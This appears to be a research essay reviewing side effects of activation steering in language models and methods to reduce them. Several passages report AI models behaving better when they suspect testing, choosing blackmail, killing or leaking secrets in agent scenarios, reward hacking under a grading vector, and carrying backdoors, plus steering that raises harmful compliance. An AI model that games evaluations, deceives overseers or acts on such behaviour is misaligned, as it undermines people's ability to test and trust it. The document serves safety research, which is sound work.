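Luo and colleagues have already run much of the third experiment, but they scored only the intended trait and fluency. A judge could also count invented biographies and unrequested stories in the corrected and uncorrected answers, with steering strengths chosen so that both sets show the same amount of the intended trait. If the correction removed the repetition but left the biographies, unusual activations would not explain the persona shift.

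## Do side effects show that a direction encodes more than its intended concept?

Side effects alone don't show that a direction encodes more than its intended concept. They show that adding the vector changed a behaviour, which can happen because the vector contains an extra concept, because the model infers something from the intended one, or because adding almost any vector of that size would have the same effect. The last possibility is a real problem in some safety tests. In one, a vector for which shelf a book was on changed a model's rate of choosing blackmail about as much as a vector for being tested did.

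### From "v caused B" to "v encodes B"

Suppose we add a cheerfulness vector, v, and the model claims a human past. Call that claim B. There are three ways to read the result:

- **Extra content:** v includes a component for having a human past, perhaps because the cheerful examples mentioned one.
- **Inference:** v represents only cheerfulness, but the model has learned that cheerful speakers tend to be people, and later layers supply the past.
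- **Generic push:** the activations moved far enough to tip the model out of its usual answer, and many other vectors of the same length would have done it too.

The steering experiment alone can't separate these. For a small push, the change in B is roughly

change in B ≈ α(g · v)

where g is the direction that raises B fastest. It depends on the prompt and on everything the later layers do. Suppose activations have two numbers, the first for cheerfulness and the second for a human past. If v = (1, 0.5) and g = (0, 1), then g · v = 0.5, and all of it comes from the human past inside v. If v = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, 1), then g · v is again 0.5, but now v contains only cheerfulness and the later layers do the rest. A researcher who measures B sees the same number both times.

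*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering could raise the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the target behaviour. The paper attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that control refusal. If this explanation is correct, the vectors encode more than their intended concepts.

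Side effects are easiest to interpret in a model whose habits the researchers chose themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles) during evaluations but not in real use. A vector that suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation made it act as if it were in real use. Because the training had tied type hints to evaluation, the vector could change the model's use of them without containing anything about Python.

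The automated-grading vector is harder to classify. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* discusses an inference explanation, in which the vector gives the model evidence about what will earn a reward. This would explain more reward hacking when the implied grader is a script and more warmth when it is a human. The paper expresses doubt that this could explain everything, since a script has no obvious reason to reward killing someone.

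### Steering against evaluation awareness

The distinction matters most where developers use steering as a safety test. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so Anthropic steers its models away from that suspicion and checks whether they behave worse. But if the vector also directly makes the model behave worse, the extra bad behaviour is not evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

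Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using sparse autoencoder features and contrast pairs about real and fictional scenarios. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a second-hand account, gives a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it. Similar steering of Claude Opus 4.5 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but had little effect on its misbehaviour.

Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not to that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random ones had "substantially smaller effects". This is good evidence that the increase in that test was not simply the result of adding any vector.

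The side effects of suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 leave this question open, as Anthropic recognised. Its card for the model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports a modest overall increase in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. One explanation is that Opus 4.6 would assist misuse more often in real use than tests suggest. The other is that the model recognises misuse partly by asking "is this a test?", and would also ask this, and benefit from it, in real use. In that case, a vector that removed only evaluation awareness would still weaken the model's defences. thezvi says this should not be too hard to test.

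It's also unclear how well such vectors produce their intended effect. According to thezvi, steering reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested but, at least by some measures, did not much reduce its unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic estimated this unstated awareness with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Its vector came from 16 contrast pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Steering with it clearly reduced refusals (p < 0.0001), but the drop in remarks about being evaluated could have been chance (p = 0.073). Changing selected neurons instead suppressed those remarks far more, at a similar refusal rate. P-values don't measure effect size,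 so these two don't prove that steering reduced refusals more than it reduced the remarks. But someone who measured only refusals would probably have attributed the drop to reduced awareness, with little evidence that awareness had changed.

### The bookshelf vector

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where an AI agent can resort to blackmail. Outside the team's own post, the fullest public account of the numbers and vectors is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news article labelled as AI-generated, so the finer details may be inaccurate.

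Researchers compared evaluation-awareness vectors with vectors from unrelated sentence pairs. One pair was "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top". Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said that it was in an evaluation. The shelf vector affected blackmail about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with real use.

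I doubt anyone would conclude that the "bottom shelf" vector encodes blackmail, so an effect of the same size from the evaluation vector can't show that the evaluation vector encodes blackmail, or even that it worked by reducing evaluation awareness. The equal effects don't rule out either claim, because two vectors can have the same effect for different reasons. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work done before anyone relies on them.

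A behaviour that rises when steering in one direction and falls in the other is weak evidence that the direction encodes more than its intended concept. The formula above predicts this reversal for any vector whose push is small enough, since replacing v with −v changes the sign of g · v. The opposite effects of the two shelves could still reflect meaning, because English links "high" with good and "low" with bad, and a vector from one pair of sentences could carry that association.

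The UK team steered every layer of GLM-5 at once, which is a large intervention. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports that steering all 64 layers of its model in pilot runs made the text incoherent, so the study switched to a subset. The UK team's checks on mathematics and tool calling suggest that GLM-5 did not break down in this way. But the effects did not always grow with steering strength, and a single vector could reduce both the remarks about testing and the misbehaviour in runs without such remarks.

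### How much can a random vector do?

The bookshelf vector at least came from English sentences. The commenter who took apart the automated-grading vector also tried one made of random numbers, scaled to the same length. These are the results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3:

| Test | Grading vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of killing in the agent scenario | 14% → 84% | 54% → 36% |
| Rate of leaking secrets | 34% → 92% | 94% → 48% |
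| Reward-hacking gap | 5 → 32 | 17 → 14 |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.881 → 0.796 | 0.853 → 0.857 |

The random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, close to the grading vector's 58. The commenter concluded that the agent scenarios were robust only at the lower strength of 0.1.

That may be too harsh on the killing result. All the printed rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per setting. If so, the standard error of the random vector's effect on leaking is

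√(0.94 × 0.06/50 + 0.48 × 0.52/50) ≈ 0.08

and 46 points is almost six times that, far too much for chance. Its 18-point effect on killing is less than two standard errors and could be noise. The grading vector moved killing by 70 points in the other direction. So the random vector badly damages the claim that leaking has something to do with grading, and does much less damage to the same claim about killing.

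One random vector is a poor sample, though. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used six, which gives some idea of the spread. Without steering, the model in one of its tests scored 49.7 for deceiving by omission. These are the lowest and highest scores among the six:

| Steering strength | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 44.7 | 59.9 | 15.2 |
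| −1.5 | 40.2 | 63.8 | 23.6 |

The spread is nearly proportional to the strength, as we would expect if each random vector overlapped slightly with g by chance. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/√d with any given direction. GPT-2-XL uses 1,600 numbers per token, so the typical similarity is about ±0.025. This overlap is small but almost never exactly zero, and a strong enough push makes its effect noticeable.

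The spread of the random vectors' scores also affects how to interpret results from the real vectors. At a strength of −1.5, one vector derived from deception prompts reduced omission to 14.2, far outside the random range. In the fabrication test, another raised the score by almost half, from 6.2 to 9.1. But the random vectors gave scores from 3.1 to 11.8, so that increase can't be distinguished from the effect of a random vector.

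### Why did random vectors do so little elsewhere?

In Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviours, a random vector moved scores by only about 0.007 points. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 2 9B, where random vectors left the main score for analogy-rich writing at about 3.22, while an analogy vector of the same length raised it to 3.94.

Steering strength can't be the whole explanation, though it is the obvious one, since Ong and colleagues normally limited it to keep the text readable. Their random vector did little even at 7.5 times the usual strength. In the grading replication, the vector that changed leaking by 46 points hardly affected TruthfulQA, reward hacking or personality scores at the same strength in the same model.

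The difference between those tests is a better clue. TruthfulQA averages over hundreds of questions, and each personality score, if the commenter kept to the original post's design, over 20. The leaking rate comes from runs of one kind of scenario. The direction g varies from prompt to prompt, so a random vector should raise a score on some prompts and lower it on others, and an average hides this. Suppose a random push shifts the score on each prompt by a typical 0.1 points, up or down at random. Over the 96 prompts that Ong and colleagues used, the average would typically move by only

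0.1/√96 ≈ 0.01 points.

Their figure of 0.007 is therefore compatible with visible changes on individual prompts. A vector for a real concept is more likely to move many prompts the same way, so its effect remains after averaging across prompts. Running a single scenario many times doesn't average out effects specific to that scenario. An agent scenario also ends in an all-or-nothing outcome after many steps, so a small early change may decide whether the secret gets out.

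How the comparison vector was made probably matters as well. A random vector is spread over every dimension, including many that later layers may barely use. The bookshelf vector is the difference between two activations the model produced while reading English, so more of it should lie in directions that affect later layers. This would explain why vectors from unrelated pairs had such large effects in GLM-5 while random vectors had much smaller effects in Opus 4.6. But those are different models, and a fair test would use both kinds of vector in each.

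The effects of random vectors may also depend on the model. The clearest ones described so far, on disclaimers, sycophancy and leaking, all came from Qwen models. That could be a coincidence, and I would want to see the same random vectors tested on several model families before drawing a conclusion.

Comparing a direction with random vectors can also show that it has no special effect. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. The researchers used a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for catching such models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who feared a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

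### One direction, four tasks

So far we have assumed that a direction at least has a fixed meaning, even if we don't know what it is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attacks that assumption. This hypothesis is the idea behind most steering, that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. Hewitt takes two more specific claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

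- **Intensity as scaling:** a longer push along a concept's direction means more of that concept.
- **Composition as addition:** adding two concepts' vectors gives text with both concepts.

Hewitt ran two experiments on common language models, and each contradicts one of these claims. In the first, Hewitt found a single vector that steers for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One task was negative sentiment, for prompts such as a request for a few sentences about visiting the corner shop. In the second, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

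This sounds stranger than it is. A model's layers are not linear, and three simple units are enough to produce the second result. Each unit below outputs 0 whenever its sum is negative:

| Push added | Task 1: x − y | Task 2: y − x | Task 3: x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here x and y are the two numbers in the push. Neither vector contains any of task 3, but together they produce only task 3. Units with thresholds can likewise respond to only one range of strengths along a direction, as the first experiment requires.

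If real steering vectors behave like this, a side effect depends on the strength and context as well as the vector, so "v encodes B" is an incomplete claim. An invented biography that appears at strength 3 may not appear at strength 1, even in a weaker form. Cosine similarities also become harder to interpret, because we can infer a vector's effects from its parts only if the effects of the parts add up.

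Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors that produced the wanted behaviour, with a penalty on unwanted changes to the model's output probabilities. A natural objection is that the side effects may come from this method, because such a search can find unusual vectors that no average of ordinary activations would produce.

Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call difference-of-means or sparse autoencoder vectors more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. Averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also strange objects, and the gradient descent vectors steer better while preserving more of the text's quality. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

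David Africa takes the other side in *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors*, a post from September 2026. As Hewitt summarises it, Africa argues that difference-of-means vectors should work, partly because they are natural in some sense. Hewitt sees some merit in this but thinks these vectors don't work particularly well compared with ones found by search.

I think the objection is stronger than Hewitt allows. A vector can steer very well and still be untypical, so better steering doesn't answer it. The experiments prove that a direction *can* have four unrelated effects, but not how often an ordinary steering vector does. The grading replication offers a rough check, because the commenter steered with the two parts of the vector separately. It is rough because the commenter had removed the overlap between the parts, so they don't sum exactly to the original. If effects add, the whole vector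 should lower agreeableness by 16 points and raise power-seeking by 17. It lowered agreeableness by 15 and raised power-seeking by 14. Narcissism should rise by 16 and psychopathy by 7, but narcissism rose by 9 and psychopathy didn't change. Some of these predictions are clearly off, but the results look nothing like an unrelated third behaviour.

Hewitt doesn't claim that linear directions never occur. The practical advice is to expect that a model may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to put effort into strong evaluations. One could also rerun the first experiment without the search, by taking a few hundred ordinary difference-of-means vectors, raising the strength of each, and counting how many start to produce an unrelated behaviour while the text stays coherent.

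### What would show that a direction encodes an extra concept?

The test needs at least 19 comparison vectors to meet the usual 5% threshold. With only six, v would produce the largest increase in B one time in seven (14%) even if it were no different from the others. With 19, that chance falls to one in 20. Some of the comparison vectors should come from unrelated contrast pairs, built in the same way as v and added at the same length, layers and token positions. The test should also cover many different prompts, for the reasons above.

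**Remove the suspected concept from the vector.** This means estimating a direction b for it from separate examples, scaling b to length 1, and steering with

v′ = v − (v · b)b

Removing the component of v = (1, 0.5) along b = (0, 1) gives v′ = (1, 0). If the model steered with v′ stays cheerful but stops claiming to have a past, and removing a random component of the same size doesn't stop those claims, then v probably encodes more than cheerfulness.

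Another test is to remove the suspected direction from the model's later activations rather than from the steering vector. Kocielnik and colleagues did something close to this. They suspected that twelve "shortcut" directions lay behind some of the steering effects on their risk questionnaires, and removed those directions from the model's activations while it answered. The effect disappeared (the median share remaining was −0.11), whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it intact (0.99). This shows that the effect depends on those directions, but not that the steering vector contained them, because removing a direction from the activations also blocks anything the model infers after steering. The two kinds of removal are most useful together. Suppose a cheerfulness vector makes the model claim a human past. If removing the human-past direction from the vector doesn't stop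 the claim, but removing it from the later activations does, the model probably inferred the past from cheerfulness.

A negative result is less informative. In 2024 jacob g w reported finding several steering vectors in one model that were all at right angles to one another but produced very similar behaviours. After b is removed, v could therefore still contain another direction that produces the same behaviour. Likewise, the grading vector could still contain something that produces ruthless conduct, even though its similarity with a direction for ruthlessness is near zero.

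Two estimates of the same vector rarely match perfectly, so the similarity between different vectors is best judged against how closely such estimates agree. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) built a vector for hiding an instruction and rebuilt it from random subsets of the contrast pairs. In MiniMax-M2.5, versions made from five pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.791 with the full version, and versions made from 40 pairs had 0.978. In two Qwen models, the vectors for harmless and harmful concealment were as similar as two estimates of a single direction would be, while in MiniMax-M2.5 there was a small but reliable difference. By this standard, the similarity of 0.757 between the grading vector and the correctness-or-quality direction looks higher than it would against a maximum of 1, because even a deliberate rebuild of the whole vector reached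 only 0.863.

One test is to put the concept in the prompt instead of steering. If telling a model to be cheerful also produces the night nurse, the model links the two even without the vector. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reworded tasks to look more or less like automatically graded ones, and in preliminary results the effects went the same way as with steering. This makes a generic push a less likely explanation and inference a more likely one. It doesn't rule out extra content in the direction, because a reworded task may add cues of its own, as contrast pairs do.

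## Can side effects be reduced without losing the intended effect?

Researchers can partly reduce side effects without losing the intended effect. Several methods produce more of the intended effect for the same loss of coherence or accuracy by changing where, when, how strongly or in which direction researchers steer. There is less evidence for reducing side effects that leave the text fluent, such as shifts in persona or genre. Activation capping keeps a model close to its usual assistant character, but its developers tested it on models led out of character by prompts and conversations, not by steering vectors. Researchers have barely studied unwanted stories and verse.

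### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that much of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B's recycling advice came from adding the humour vector to the residual stream. The residual stream also carries information about facts, places and times. A difference of means computed there includes some of this unrelated information along with the trait, and a high steering strength amplifies both.

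They therefore looked for the point where a trait enters the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which contains the attention heads, and a second part that processes each token separately. They computed a vector for each trait at the input and output of every part and compared the vectors' directions. In Qwen, the trait's direction in the residual stream changed gradually at first, shifted sharply at the attention part of layer 20 and then stayed almost the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp shift came at layer 14. When they steered the output of one part at a time, the traits became much stronger only at these attention parts, except that hallucination in Qwen responded at layer 19.

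The output of an attention part is the sum of what its heads contribute, so each head gets a score:

contribution of a head = (the head's share of the trait vector) · (the trait vector for the whole attention output)

In each model, the same three heads scored much higher than the rest for nearly every trait. To check that these heads matter, Izawa and colleagues prompted the models to show a trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait faded, while coherence and MMLU scores held up. In Qwen, zeroing random heads did not make the trait fade.

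The table compares steering the residual stream at the end of the layer with steering only the three heads. The scores are averages out of 100 at a coherence of 80 or above, under neutral prompts. They use a more conservative version of the earlier measure, so the figures for humour are lower.

| Trait | Qwen, residual stream | Qwen, three heads | Llama, residual stream | Llama, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
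| Evil | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Sycophantic | 9.6 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Hallucinating | 26.0 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| Humorous | 10.7 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 47.1 |
| Defeatist | 3.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 23.2 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 93.1 |

Humour is close to the best case. Neither method could make the models very evil while keeping them coherent, and both easily added passion. The heads did better at suppressing a trait the prompt had asked for. In Llama, the suppression score for hallucination rose from 13.7 to 89.2 (higher is better).

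In these two models, a head's output passes through a fixed matrix and then joins the residual stream, so adding a constant vector to three heads is the same as adding a particular constant vector to the residual stream just after attention. Steering the heads must therefore help because the resulting vector is better, not because it leaves the residual stream unsteered. The vector may be better because it contains less unrelated material, as the noise explanation suggests, but Izawa and colleagues did not measure that material directly.

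The method is harder to apply in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, where such heads were spread over several layers, making it harder to pick a small set. The same heads also carry humour, defeatism and malice, so they seem to control a model's manner in general. More precise steering through them could therefore leave a persona shift intact, or even make it more convincing.

### Activation capping

A constant push acts on every token, whether or not the token needs it. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor on the Assistant Axis, the direction towards a model's default assistant character, and intervene only when an activation falls below it:

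h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection (how far h extends along v), and τ is the floor. With a floor of 5, capping and a constant push of 3 treat two activations like this:

| Projection before | ⟨h, v⟩ − τ | min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0) | After capping | After a constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

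Both methods rescue the first activation, but only capping leaves the second alone. Neither changes anything at right angles to v.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured projections for 912,000 answers from the model, some as the default assistant and others in different characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. The 25th is also roughly the average projection for ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably adjusts a good share of those too. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

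The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a cut of that size would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of the answers harmful.

With capping, performance stayed about the same on four benchmarks: IFEval, the knowledge exam MMLU Pro, the mathematics test GSM8k and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Some settings raised scores slightly. However, Lu and colleagues show the scores in a chart without giving the numbers, and they used these same tests to choose the best setting from many, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Small changes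 also mean little, since switching software alone lowered scores by 2% to 3% in a related experiment.

Replayed conversations show capping's effect on persona more directly. In one, a simulated user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people. The unsteered model promised "I will be with you forever", while the capped model still offered support but encouraged contact with others. In another, the user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. The capped model took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping therefore doesn't stop role-play, and a capped model might still give itself a name and a career.

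Capping could in principle be combined with another steering vector. Suppose a cheerfulness vector lowers the projection by 1 for each unit of strength. At a strength of 4, an activation that started at 7 would drop to 3. The cap would return it to 5 and leave the rest of the cheerfulness vector in place. If the night nurse persona appears because the activation has moved away from the assistant, the cap should make it less likely. But if cheerfulness itself depends on that movement, the cap would weaken it too. Lu and colleagues did not run this experiment, which would directly test whether capping reduces persona shifts that occur as a side effect of steering.

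### Letting the activation set the strength

A floor works for a trait that should always be present. For something that should be absent, such as toxicity, the useful question is whether there is anything to suppress. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first released in December 2025, answer it separately for each token and layer. When the intervention is a plain added vector, their rule becomes

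h′ = h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A small classifier with weights w and b sets the gate, g, between 0 and 1 by estimating how closely the activation resembles activations from unwanted text. If α = 2, a token with g = 0.05 gets a push of 0.1v and a token with g = 0.9 gets 1.8v. The researchers trained the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic.

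They then chose, for each method, the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. These are the results for a difference-of-means vector in Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Steering | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Constant strength | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Gated strength | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |

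The gate removed about a third of the remaining toxicity, with nearly the same side effects. The improvement was similar in a smaller Qwen model (from 13.7% to 8.6%) and less in Gemma 2 2B (from 4.5% to 3.5%).

In a demonstration with a harmless topic, researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With constant steering, the genre clearly shifted. The model broke off the story and wrote about creating "an instance of the 'User' class", as in a programming tutorial. With the gate, it continued the story, writing that the old man had many children and loved them very much, even though the maximum steering strength was twice as high.

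Gating confines the damage to text where steering is active, but it did not repair that text. After a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided mentioning the fruit but wrote that the monkey "lives in the file". Gating therefore helps a lot with a filter that is rarely needed, but it would do little for a cheerfulness vector that is meant to affect every answer.

### Choosing a less damaging direction

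Even at one token and one strength, there are many ways to move an activation towards a concept. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that disturbs other concepts least. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1 and searches for a new activation x:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to d · x = a and length of x = 1

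The first constraint fixes how strongly x must align with the target, and the second keeps the activation's length unchanged. The quantity to minimise reflects how much the move affects other concepts. For a concept with direction f, the change is f · (x − h), and the average of its square over all other concepts has this form. Nobody can list all of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. Movement along directions heavily used in ordinary activations is therefore penalised more.

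Suppose that h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target is d = (1, 0, 0), the required alignment is 0.6, and Σ weights the three coordinates by 1, 9 and 1.

| Method | New activation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest rotation towards d | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.6² + 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² ≈ 0.52 |
| COAST | (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) | 0.6² + 9 × 0.03² + 0.24² ≈ 0.43 |

Both activations contain the same amount of the target. COAST mostly spares the heavily weighted second number and changes the third one more.

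Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests. They measured the share of attacks that succeeded and the models' accuracy on six short benchmarks. In Gemma 2 9B, simple vector addition reached a success rate of 30% to 40% but lowered accuracy by 10% to 20%. A method that rotates activations within one fixed plane preserved accuracy but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Across the models, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with addition at the same success rate, and COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than the fixed-plane method's.

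The shortest rotation also preserves the activation's length but does not use Σ. Compared with it, COAST changed the success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points and accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points, averaged over steering strengths. Most of COAST's advantage over simple addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which doesn't require estimating how other concepts are arranged.

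Nguyen and colleagues also report that their measure of damage predicts accuracy well, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But they calculated these correlations across different steering strengths. Stronger steering increases the measured damage and lowers accuracy, so almost anything that grows with strength, such as the size of the change to the activations, could correlate strongly with accuracy.

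They did not test this, but the formula allows extra weight on any direction that matters to the user. A large weight on the Assistant Axis would heavily penalise moving away from the assistant character, so the search would favour ways of making the model cheerful that preserve that character.

### Steering during training

All these methods alter the model while it answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to steer only during training. In its experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, made the models more malicious, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Steering against these traits after training reversed the change but lowered MMLU scores.

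Steering towards the bad trait during training worked better. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Suppose the flawed data would push a trait up by 5 units. If a vector already supplies those 5 units, there is little need for training to change the weights. Removing the vector after training then removes the trait. This method prevented most of the unwanted change with little or no loss on MMLU.

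A follow-up found that side effects can depend heavily on when steering is applied. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more, perhaps because new facts and invented ones are hard to tell apart for a model previously trained on neither. Steering either during or after training could bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores, while steering during training left accuracy at 79% and MMLU scores largely intact.

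The same researchers tested whether steering during training does harm when there is nothing to prevent. They trained the model on sound medical answers and on its own answers, neither of which made it worse. Steering barely affected MMLU scores. It did change the model's behaviour, though in a welcome way, by reducing sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't show whether the model also became colder or more argumentative.

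This approach is better for coherence because nothing pushes the activations when the model is in use. But it requires access to training and takes effort to undo. It can prevent an unwanted trait, but it doesn't replace a vector that someone wants to turn up for one conversation.

### Have these methods been tested on all four side effects?

Not one of them has.

| Method | Persona shift | Genre shift | Format collapse | Incoherence |
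|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention heads | Only as the intended effect | Not tested | IFEval | Judged on written answers |
| Activation capping | Harmful role-play and a few conversations | Not tested | IFEval | Not scored separately |
| Gated strength | Not tested | A few examples | Not tested | Perplexity on existing text |
| COAST | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Perplexity |
| Steering during training | Only as the intended effect | Not tested | Not tested | Not scored separately |

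Steering the three heads gave the best IFEval results when the added trait was humour, passion or defeatism. For malice, sycophancy and hallucination, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered instruction-following and MMLU scores less than steering the heads did.

### Would a prompt do as well?

When the goal is to add an ordinary trait, prompting instead of steering can often reduce side effects without losing the intended effect. In the examples from Izawa and colleagues, a prompt alone gave the recycling advice a much higher humour score than steering three heads did on average, though its coherence was just below 80. A prompt alone also gave the bookshop post a passion score of 93.0 with a coherence of 94.4. These are single examples, but they agree with Yang and colleagues, who found no steering method that beat a good prompt without larger side effects.

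The case for steering over prompting is stronger when someone else controls the prompt. Capping counteracts instructions meant to change the model's character, which a competing instruction might fail to override. Lu and colleagues did not test a competing instruction, though, so a reminder to stay an AI assistant might achieve part of the same effect. The gating and COAST experiments compared steering methods only with each other and with unsteered models. The experiment with new facts compared only the two kinds of steering, so we don't know whether an instruction to admit uncertainty would have reduced hallucination with fewer side effects.

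Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, try to improve steering by making it work more like prompting. They take an answer that a model wrote under a prompt such as "be sycophantic" and run it through the model again without that prompt. The difference in activations with and without the prompt shows what the prompt did at each token. The prompt affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes them all equally.

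They then trained a small function to imitate this pattern:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The steering strength again depends on the activation, but the function that sets it is trained on the effects of a successful prompt instead of on examples of unwanted text. In tests on several models, this method outperformed existing steering methods, especially among highly coherent answers. It also compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks, one of them for personas. This is the best evidence here that steering can match a prompt without reducing coherence.

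A function trained to imitate a prompt could also learn the prompt's side effects. If "be cheerful" sometimes leads the model to invent a night nurse, the function may learn to do the same. Heyman and Vandeputte already use AI judges to check that the prompted answers show the trait and are coherent. A third judge could reject answers that invent a human past or turn into a story, so that the function learns only from cheerful answers in which the model remains an assistant.
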